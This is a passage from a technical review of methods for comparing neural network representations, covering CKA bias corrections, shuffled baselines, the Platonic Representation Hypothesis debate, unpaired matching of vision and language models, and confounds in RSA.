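where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal stays at zero, and every row of the adjusted table sums to zero. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary CKA. It needs at least four stimuli, because with three all the adjusted entries are zero. The score can also be negative.

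Murphy and colleagues compared a random layer of 1,024 units with random layers of 10 to 250,000 units on 1,024 stimuli. The formula above predicts that ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings. For magnetic resonance scans of people looking at 720 pictures, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the network and brain responses were matched by picture than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the matched responses and zero for the shuffled ones. It showed no similarity for magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields.

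The size of a brain region can also distort comparisons. In these scans, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. By the calculation above, random data with 997 voxels would score about twice as high against any given network layer as random data with 112.

### When the units are also a sample

Debiased CKA treats the stimuli as a sample from a larger set but takes the units as given. Murphy and colleagues present it as a cure for sensitivity to the number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. If two populations of units really are similar, and a researcher records a random sample from each, debiased CKA is too low on average:

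expected score ≈ true CKA / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/p₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of recorded units, and γ is the effective dimension of each full population. γ is the square of the sum of the variances along all principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one component has nearly all the variance. The approximation assumes that every unit has the same variance.

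The numerator of CKA doesn't have this bias because it compares units of one network with units of the other. The denominator is too large because it compares each network with itself, and so includes products of a unit with itself.

Suppose two networks sample their units from the same population, which has an effective dimension of 100. Their expected score is 0.34 with 50 units each and 0.91 with 1,000 units each. Wider networks can therefore seem more similar even if the population never changes. This is a special case of the noise model in the previous section, with v = (γ − 1)/p, and Kornblith and colleagues' results for narrow networks conflict with it in the same way.

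Chun and colleagues' estimator also omits the products of a unit with itself. They tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They compared separate sets of electrodes in the same region of one animal, where the true CKA should be 1 on average. The older estimators fell well short of 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new one came close to 1 even with very few electrodes. The new estimator still has a small bias, because CKA involves a division and a square root.

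Whether to use this correction for an artificial network depends on the research question. A researcher can usually record every unit in a layer, so a description of that layer can be complete. The three hidden units of a colour-naming network are also not a random sample from a larger population, because they learned to do the task together.

### Comparing the score with shuffled stimuli

A shuffled baseline works with any measure and needs no formula for the bias. Gröger and colleagues use it as follows:

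1. Compute the score with the correct pairing of stimuli.
2. Shuffle the stimuli of one network and recompute the score. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. If the networks are unrelated, the original score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
4. If the original score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

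A perfect score stays at 1. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05.

For ordinary linear CKA, the average score over all possible shuffles is exactly √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers' responses to these stimuli. For random numbers, this gives almost the same values as the first formula. In a trained layer, a few directions may account for most of the variance, which makes chance scores much lower than the width suggests. For example, two layers of 10,000 units, each with an effective dimension of 20, have a chance score of only about 0.02 on 1,000 stimuli.

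The average can also be surprisingly high. For networks X and Z from the three-stimulus example, the average linear CKA over the six possible labellings is 0.76. Their own score of 0.53 looks like moderate similarity, though it is the lowest of the six.

The procedure assumes that any stimulus could be swapped with any other if the networks were unrelated. This assumption fails for grouped stimuli such as Townsend's faces, which need the stricter method of shuffling whole groups. The result also depends on the threshold. The result shows how far the score exceeds chance but does not estimate a true similarity.

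Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 such pairs. If the networks are unrelated, on average about 14 of these pairs will exceed their own 5% thresholds. Deeper networks therefore tend to have higher maximum scores because there are more pairs.

Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recompute the scores for all pairs and record the highest. They repeat this for each shuffle and compare the original maximum with the recorded ones. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which affects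 how many independent chances there are of a high score. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the uncorrected maximum was higher for networks with 128 layers than for those with 2, but the corrected maximum didn't change with depth. The next section covers comparisons between image and text models, where the correction makes a large difference.

### Removing similarity already present in the inputs

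Shuffling also breaks the link between the two networks' inputs, so it can't show how much of a score comes from the inputs alone. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to subtract the inputs' contribution.

They compute a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs, using the same measure of similarity as for the hidden layers. For each network's table K, they find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best and subtract it:

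remainder = K − aK⁰, where a = ΣK⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ(K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They then compare the two remainders. For CKA, they first remove any negative eigenvalues, because a table of dot products can't have them. For RSA, they skip this step and compute a rank correlation.

One demonstration compared the first layers of two pairs of ResNets on 20 CIFAR-10 images. The first pair were random networks, made by adding large random numbers to the weights of a trained network. The second pair were that trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

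| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA | After removing input similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The correction reverses the order, so the trained pair now scores higher. But 0.43 is still a high score for two random networks. Some of that score may come from self-similarity, since there were only 20 pictures and Cui and colleagues used ordinary CKA.

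A larger test examined whether networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were more alike than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA distinguished either none or 28% of the trained pairs from random pairs, depending on how the random networks were made. The corrected version distinguished all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished more than 4%.

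The method assumes that input similarity adds linearly to hidden similarity. Cui and colleagues found that squares and higher powers of the input similarities explained little more in a trained ResNet, although they helped slightly in the deeper layers. The method also assumes that both networks have the same input table, K⁰, but Laakso and Cottrell's real and binary networks have different ones. One could subtract each network's own input table, but the result would depend on how well a linear fit captures the effect of each code.

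The subtraction can also remove too much. For Townsend's hue networks, it would remove the arrangement already present in the average spectra, even if the networks preserved and used it. Networks with a low corrected score therefore share little beyond what a linear fit to the inputs explains, but they may still be very similar.

### Centred kernel distance

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator when the units are a sample, meaning that no formula using a limited number of units gives the correct value on average in every case.

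Their proof uses a simple example. Every unit in one network responds to the stimuli in pattern A. In the other network, a fraction q of the units respond in pattern A and the rest in pattern B, which is uncorrelated with A and has the same variance. The true CKA is then

q / √[q² + (1 − q)²]

Suppose a researcher records one unit from the second network. An estimator can return one value for pattern A and another for pattern B, so its average is a straight line in q. If the estimator is correct on average at q = 0 and q = 1, the line runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at q = 0.5, where the true value is 0.71. With N units, the average is a polynomial in q of degree at most N, and no polynomial matches the square-root formula over a whole range of q.

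Xiong and colleagues therefore study a distance instead. They divide each network's dot products by its number of units, centre them, and average the squared difference between the two networks' values over pairs of stimuli. The square root of this average is the centred kernel distance, or CKD. Harvey and colleagues analysed the same measure in 2024 under another name.

In the example, CKD² is 2(1 − q)² if both patterns have variance 1. Two units from the second network are enough to estimate it without bias, because the estimator gives 2 if both units show pattern B, which happens with probability (1 − q)², and 0 otherwise. The general estimator leaves out every product that uses the same stimulus or the same unit twice.

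Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the variance of this estimator:

variance < C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

The constant C depends on how extreme the units' responses can get. The bound does not depend directly on the dimension of the stimulus space, so the distance is not necessarily harder to estimate for natural images than for simple patterns.

With 1,000 stimuli and layers of 50 and 1,000 units, ε is 0.022. Using 10,000 stimuli lowers it only to 0.021, because the 50-unit layer contributes 0.02 by itself. Xiong and colleagues advise experimenters to record about as many units as they show stimuli. This is useful for brain recordings, but adding units to an artificial network would mean training a different one.

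They also derive the formula for random layers but interpret it in the opposite way to Murphy and colleagues. If the number of units grows without limit while the stimuli stay fixed, all stimuli become equally far apart in both random layers, so the layers' geometries are identical and the true CKA is 1. If the number of stimuli grows without limit while the units stay fixed, the true CKA is 0. The score of 0.50 for 1,000 units and 1,000 stimuli therefore underestimates the first value and overestimates the second. For CKD, the order of the limits doesn't matter.

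CKD's main drawback is that it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a network quadruples its dot products, so CKD would give a nonzero distance between the network and its doubled copy. This is a serious problem when input encodings produce activations of different sizes. Rescaling the layers first would bring back the kind of division that makes CKA hard to estimate. Xiong and colleagues leave normalisation to future work and don't claim that CKD is a better measure in general.

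### What to report for unequal widths

A linear CKA of 0.60 between a 50-unit layer and a 1,000-unit layer means little unless the paper reporting it also gives the number of stimuli and says whether the calculation included the diagonal. The widths reported should be those of the tables used in the calculation, after any averaging over positions. The paper should also say whether it treats the units as complete layers or as samples. It should give the effective dimensions too, because they determine the chance score of ordinary CKA.

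Researchers must compute the shuffled baseline from the same activations and describe any groups that the shuffling kept together. If they searched for the best pair of layers, they should report how many pairs they compared and repeat the search in every shuffle. They should also report the scores for the raw inputs and for untrained networks of the same two widths.

Finally, the paper needs scores comparing retrained networks of the same width, 50 units with 50 and 1,000 with 1,000, on the same stimuli. Laakso and Cottrell used ten retrained 5-unit networks for this purpose when they compared widths.

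## Image and text models, whose inputs have no common format

Three of Laakso and Cottrell's four colour codes contained the same light readings in different formats. A photograph and its caption have much less in common. A vision model receives the photograph as a grid of colour values, and a language model receives the caption as a sequence of tokens. The caption omits most of what the photograph shows and may give a name or a date that isn't visible in it. Only the pairing of photographs with captions links the two models, but it lets researchers compare the distances between photographs in one model with the distances between captions in the other.

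### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper compares images and text to those shadows, and proposes that larger and more capable models recover more of the world that produced both.

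Their main evidence is the nearest-neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images sampled from a collection called WIT. For each image and its caption, they find the ten images closest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions closest to the caption in a language model. The score is the fraction of those ten images whose own captions are among the ten captions. They compute it for every combination of layers from the two models and keep the highest score.

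Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Vision models also resembled one another more if they did well on a wider range of visual tasks. CLIP, a vision model trained on captions as well as images, overlapped more with the language models than other vision models did, but the overlap shrank after further training on ImageNet's categories.

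The highest score was only 0.16. The chance level is about 0.01, so the models shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, where unrelated models would share 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences. A score about sixteen times the chance level is good evidence that the models have something in common, but much weaker evidence about how similar they will eventually become, because a score that has risen to 0.16 could level off almost anywhere.

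They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Suppose that the world is a series of events and that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. A contrastive learner trains by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best such learner gives observations a and b a dot product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

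log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1, they would occur together with a probability of 0.01 if they were independent. If the true figure is 0.05, their mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6. Since pictures and sentences correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only sentences arrive at the same table of dot products.

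Real captions violate the assumption that images and text correspond one-to-one. Huh and colleagues give the example of a belief in freedom of speech, which text can express much more easily than a photograph can. They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how well models of them can align. Colour is a more favourable case. When the researchers arranged colours by how often these occur near each other in photographs, the layout roughly matched those in language models and human perception.

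### What remains after correcting for width and depth

Wide layers raise the chance level of CKA, and deep networks have more pairs of layers to pick the highest score from. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same Wikipedia captions with their shuffled baseline, which corrects for both effects. They used 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, with widths from about a fifth of the number of stimuli to eight times that number. For each measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

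| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

(Procrustes distance measures how far apart two clouds of points remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other.)

After correction, the trend is much weaker for the first two measures, which depend on all the distances, though 0.45 is not zero. The trend in neighbour overlap is unaffected. Gröger and colleagues also tried CKA with a short-range Gaussian kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours, and found no alignment after correction. So the better models agree more on which stimuli are close together, but not on how close they are. Video models gave a similar result, with a clear trend in neighbour overlap only for the larger ones.

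They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours. But models with the same neighbours can have different distances, so evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis does not settle whether the Platonic one is true.

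In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They used a rank correlation within each of four model families to measure how the highest CKA over all layers changes with language model size.

| Family of language models | Trend in CKA, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
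| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction subtracts a threshold set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. For example, suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model now ranks below the small one. This reversal is misleading if the high threshold comes from a layer that did not produce the large model's score of 0.40.

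When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign in all four families. Correction hardly changed debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero. Their conclusion that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend.

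Another of their results should worry both sides, because it shows that the local trend Gröger and colleagues found stable under shuffling can depend on how researchers treat a few large values. The original study limited extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With this preprocessing, the middle layers of BLOOMZ had chance-corrected trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

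*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that global structure converges as well. Its measure compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the points in each model. But such a tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model, so the measure mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The two models shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but there was no established trend with model size.

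### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten closest neighbours may not be very close to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, with a version of OpenLLaMA.

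| Pairs searched | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more candidates, a vision model and a language model both find better matches, but they choose different ones. The vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so models that share a modality can agree on fine-grained matches. The few remaining matches between pictures and text were mostly near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

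The overlap stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the collection's size, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest collection. Among a million pairs, the trend with model quality likewise disappeared for k = 10 and returned for k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only coarse structure, and that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study is coarse too, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%.

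Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, because a fixed k covers shorter distances as the set grows. When they increased the set from 256 to 16,384 pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes imply that each doubling of the set lowered this overlap by about a third, the overlap between vision models by about 14%, and the overlap between retrained copies of one language model by less than 1%. The vision-language overlap still rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times, because chance overlap halves with each doubling.

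The two accounts are compatible. The original score compared broad neighbourhoods, and the fall does not mean that it was wrong. But it cannot support a claim that the two kinds of model arrange similar pictures in the same way.

Koepke and colleagues also looked for the missing agreement directly, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures with known categories and a long description of each picture written by another AI model. They measured agreement by the rank correlation of distances. Image and text models reached 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models across all pictures, and 77% to 85% among pictures of the same category. For category means, the correlation between image and text models was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

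Relative to vision models' scores, the models did about as well within categories as between category means, so these figures don't fit a simple division into shared coarse structure and unshared fine structure. The low figure for all pictures may partly reflect variation among individual pictures that averaging removes. Mehrer and colleagues likewise found that retrained copies of one network agree better on category means than on single pictures.

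### Captions that fit their pictures less exactly

Caption quality limits every such score. Huh and colleagues found that denser captions raised the overlap. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet test, longer descriptions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

A picture can also have many good captions, and a caption can suit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of this with a collection of 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text. As they added alternatives on one side only, the overlap fell. For example, when each text has several pictures, a picture's closest neighbour tends to be another picture for the same text, while the text's closest neighbour must be a text about something else. They treat this fall as a defect of the measure, which cannot distinguish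 disagreement between models from an uneven number of alternatives.

The captions may also explain why newer language models seemed to break the original trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia captions. On benchmarks of science, general knowledge, logic and mathematics, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did. The trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

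Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models on several sets of captions. Overlap with a vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for DOCCI, a set of detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the higher figure. The trend therefore seems to continue in newer models when the captions describe what is in the picture. However, scores on a test of arithmetic word problems had no significant correlation with overlap.

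Herbst and colleagues also provide reference points for judging these scores. On COCO and DOCCI, separately trained image and text models reached an overlap above 0.3, while two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together to match pictures with captions, scored 0.32 and 0.29 on these datasets. They scored only 0.20 on the Wikipedia captions, so the original maximum of 0.16 was better than it looks. A newer jointly trained model scored 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI.

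Separate models can have more neighbour overlap than CLIP's two encoders, probably because CLIP's training rewards placing each picture near its own caption and only indirectly rewards neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to how easily one could find the right caption for a picture.

### Matching without any pairs

All these scores use the known pairing, but Churchland thought that two solids of the same shape could be matched without one. A paired score cannot test this because it measures only how well the correct pairing fits. Thousands of wrong pairings might fit equally well, as they would if the points were almost equally spaced. Matching the points without the known pairing would show that their arrangement is irregular enough, and similar enough in both models, to identify which point is which.

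Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched categories between a vision model and a language model. For each category, they averaged the vision model's activation vectors over pictures and the language model's activation vectors over several phrases naming the category. They then searched for the pairing that made the distances between categories in one model as similar as possible to those in the other. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all.

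Most vision models did better than the 10% expected from random pairing. DINOv2 did best, matching up to 80% of categories correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a similar set with pictures from ImageNet. The results also depend on the search method. In one test where the best pairing was entirely correct, the researchers' own method found it every time, while a standard approximate method settled on worse pairings and averaged 38% of categories correct.

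Schnaus and colleagues also report accurate matching for some sets of up to about 40 categories. However, they used the true pairing to select sets with similar distances in the two models, so the result does not show that an arbitrary set of 40 categories would match. Accuracy fell in larger sets, but they could not prove that their search had found the best pairing for more than 40 categories, so these failures could come from the search as well as from the models. In a more realistic test, they clustered the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten groups without using labels and then matched the groups to names. This classified at most 51% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

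Text models are easier to match with one another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to translate one text encoder's activation vector for a passage into the vector another encoder would give it. They trained it on vectors for a million passages from one encoder and a million different passages from the other, so no passage in the training data had vectors from both.

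Vec2vec maps both kinds of vector into a common space and out again. One part of its training makes translated vectors, as a group, harder to distinguish from real vectors of the target encoder. Another penalises any change in a vector after translation into the other space and back. A third keeps the similarities between vectors consistent across the two spaces. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest match to the translated vector, among 8,192 real target vectors, was the one for the same passage.

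| Encoders compared | Vectors left unchanged | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| Built on different base models | 0% | 82% to 100% |
| Both built on the base model BERT | 99% to 100% | 99% to 100% |

The second row is weak evidence for a universal geometry. Those encoders already had nearly interchangeable vectors, probably because they inherited them from the same base model. The first row is impressive, since a random choice would be right about once in 8,000. However, it only covers encoders of equal width, because all those compared had 768 units.

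Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and passages from Wikipedia, and its translations were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the accuracy of one translation fell from 84% to 1%, and another fell from 99% to 60%. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same modality and the same kind of objective, and success with text encoders doesn't show that a similar translation would work between images and text.

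Schnaus and colleagues use only distances, so their successes are direct evidence that the distances contain enough information to recover the pairing. Vec2vec can also use the overall distribution of the vectors and reshape one space to match another, so it could succeed even where the original distances differ considerably.

### Pixels and words as a baseline

An image model and a text model could place the same items close together partly because those items are already close in the raw inputs. Photographs of snow contain many white pixels, and their captions often contain the word "snow", so two such photographs may be close in both colour and caption wording before any model has processed them.

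An easy baseline would be to shrink all the pictures to the same size and take the distance between their pixel values, and to measure the similarity of two captions by the share of words they have in common. The overlap between the nearest neighbours under these two measures would be the counterpart of Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between input codes. The baseline should use the same pictures, captions and k as the score for the trained models, since all of these affect the result.

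Untrained networks can partly substitute for a direct comparison of the inputs. The first layer of an untrained language model gives each token a random vector. In a wide layer, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two captions' average vectors roughly measures how many tokens they share. Herbst and colleagues include randomly initialised models among their reference points. Schnaus and colleagues found that shuffling the captions lowers the agreement between vision and language models even when the networks are randomly initialised, so some of the agreement between pictures and captions is present without training.

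Pixels and words can share information even if their similarity score is low. Moving an object slightly to one side changes many pixels, and two captions can describe the same scene in different words. Laakso and Cottrell's sequential code similarly determined every colour name, although the distances between its patterns barely reflected those names. If trained models score well above the raw inputs, they have turned relations hidden in the pixels and words into distances between their representations.

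## Similar scores from different mechanisms, and different scores from the same function

Two models can produce similar distances between snow scenes even though one relies on white pixels and the other on the wording of the captions. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have very different distance matrices.

### Features that share a pattern of distances

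*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) studies what it calls second-order confounds. An ordinary confound is an irrelevant feature that happens to predict the category. A second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories. For example, balloons and light bulbs are similar in both shape and surface reflectance, and dogs differ from them in both. With these stimuli, a system that represented only shape and one that represented only reflectance could have nearly the same distance matrix.

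Their first simulation involves no learning. They drew two sets of 100 points in a plane, each set in two clusters, and computed the similarity between points using two fixed rules. In one rule, similarity falls with the straight-line distance between two points, and in the other, it is the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin.

| Stimulus set | Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
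|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

In set A, points in different clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two rules give highly correlated similarity tables. In set B, the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so the cosine rule barely separates them and the correlation is low.

Dujmović and colleagues call the high score in set A a mimic effect and the change between the sets a modulation effect. The modulation effect is a problem even for someone who, like Churchland, thinks content depends on relative position, because the same two systems would have similar contents when tested on one set of stimuli and different contents on another.

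### Networks that rely on one pixel

In the next simulation, Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained other copies on pictures with one added pixel, whose position depended on the picture's category. For one of these copies, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between the positions had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the first copy's distances between categories. For two more, they chose positions whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the first copy's.

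The copies trained with the pixel classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance when it was absent. The normal network did not use the pixel. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the normal network and the copy with matching positions was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The other two copies scored much lower. On pictures without the pixel, all three copies had low scores.

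Agreement on categories explains little of that high score. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that such agreement dominates CKA when the stimuli span many categories, but Dujmović and colleagues used rank correlation on 50 pictures, and only 100 of the 1,225 pairs were within a category. Two networks that agreed only on the grouping would have a rank correlation of about 0.22. Subtracting the similarity of the raw inputs would not reveal the problem either, because one pixel hardly changes the distance between two pictures.

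Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the comparison with recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects.

| Compared with | Categories | How they placed the pixel or patch | RSA score of the network that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained VGG-16 | 10 | To match that network's distances | Near the ceiling |
| Macaque cortex | 8 | To match the macaque distances | Same as a network trained on ordinary pictures |
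| Human cortex | 6 | By hand, following the hierarchy of categories | Same as a network trained on ordinary pictures |

The macaque study used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels because the networks could not learn to rely on a single pixel from only 3,200 pictures. In both brain studies, the networks that relied on the pixel or patch started from random weights, so they had no useful features from earlier training on photographs.

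The human study answers an objection to the other two, that an accidental confound is unlikely to match a system's distances so exactly. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by category, without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near one another and away from those for inanimate ones, and within the animate categories they put those for faces near one another. Many real features, such as colour and texture, may follow the same hierarchy. When they placed the pixels at random, the score fell significantly.

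Both brain comparisons have a weakness, however, because the monkeys and the people had seen the original pictures, without any patch or pixel. The networks trained on patches would have scored low if they had seen the same pictures as the monkeys. The experiments therefore show that a confound could produce the published similarity between networks and brains, but only if the original pictures already contain one. Dujmović and colleagues write that the mistaken inference is probable as well as possible, but they acknowledge that they have not shown such confounds to be present in existing data sets, so their results support only the claim that it is possible.

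### Stimuli that separate the candidates

One defence of RSA is that researchers can choose stimuli that distinguish between the rival explanations. In 2020 Kriegeskorte, who introduced RSA, proposed "controversial stimuli" with Golan and Raju, which are inputs for which different models make conflicting predictions. This would work well for the networks that rely on a pixel, because a picture of a ship with the pixel in the position for cats would separate them from a normal network.

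Dujmović and colleagues largely accept this reply. They say they are criticizing the inferences people draw from RSA, not RSA itself, and they recommend using controversial stimuli and a wider range of data sets. They also recommend comparing a system with a distance matrix built from an explicit hypothesis, for instance that only a picture's brightness matters. A workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, 2024), calls for experiments that manipulate the images to remove the confounds.

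The reply is convincing when researchers know which explanations they want to separate. It is less convincing when the confound is unknown, because researchers cannot vary every feature and combination of features in a photograph. Cross-validation (testing on pictures held back from the analysis) does not help if the confound is present throughout the data set.

Researchers can check whether their stimuli would distinguish the candidate models by generating artificial data from each model in turn and seeing whether the comparison identifies the model that generated it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls this check the gold standard. The comparison procedure it tested identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with data on millions of triplets of stimuli.

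### A network with two tasks that looks like it has one

A high score can also hide a difference when no confound is present. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on networks that classify the same list of binary inputs in two independent ways, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The networks made no errors on new inputs in either classification, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only around 5%.

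The network can still use the hard feature despite its small variance. If the variance is ten times smaller, differences in activation are about 3.2 times smaller, and an output unit can compensate with weights about 3.2 times larger. Distances in the hidden layer do not include those output weights, so the hard feature has little effect on these distances.

An idealised calculation shows how large the effect on a score can be. Suppose the layer represents only these two features, along perpendicular directions, and all four combinations of their values are equally common. About a quarter of the stimulus pairs then fall in each row of the table.

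| The two stimuli differ in | Distance, both tasks | Distance, easy task only | Distance, hard task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy feature | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | 3.32 | 1 | 1 |

Distances in the network with both tasks correlate at 0.97 with those in the easy-task network and at 0.20 with those in the hard-task network. If the two features had equal variance, both correlations would be 0.68.

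Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Under RSA, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained on only the easy task and very different from one trained on only the hard task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments and notes that the comparisons used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the review, challenges the assumption behind many such analyses that the features with the most variance matter most to the computation.

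Using stimuli that all share the same value of the easy feature would also help here. The distances in the idealised two-task network would then depend only on the hard feature, and their correlation with the distances in the hard-task network would be 1. In a real network, other sources of variance would lower this figure. The researcher also has to know about the easy feature to hold it constant.

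Neuroscientists often treat the agreement between two individuals as the highest score any model could achieve, and the scores between retrained networks set the same ceiling for artificial networks. Lampinen and colleagues show that a network can exceed this ceiling without being able to do the same tasks. In one of their experiments, networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same input units.

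### Why hard features agree less

The order of learning explains part of the bias, because networks tend to learn easy features first and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features but did not eliminate it.

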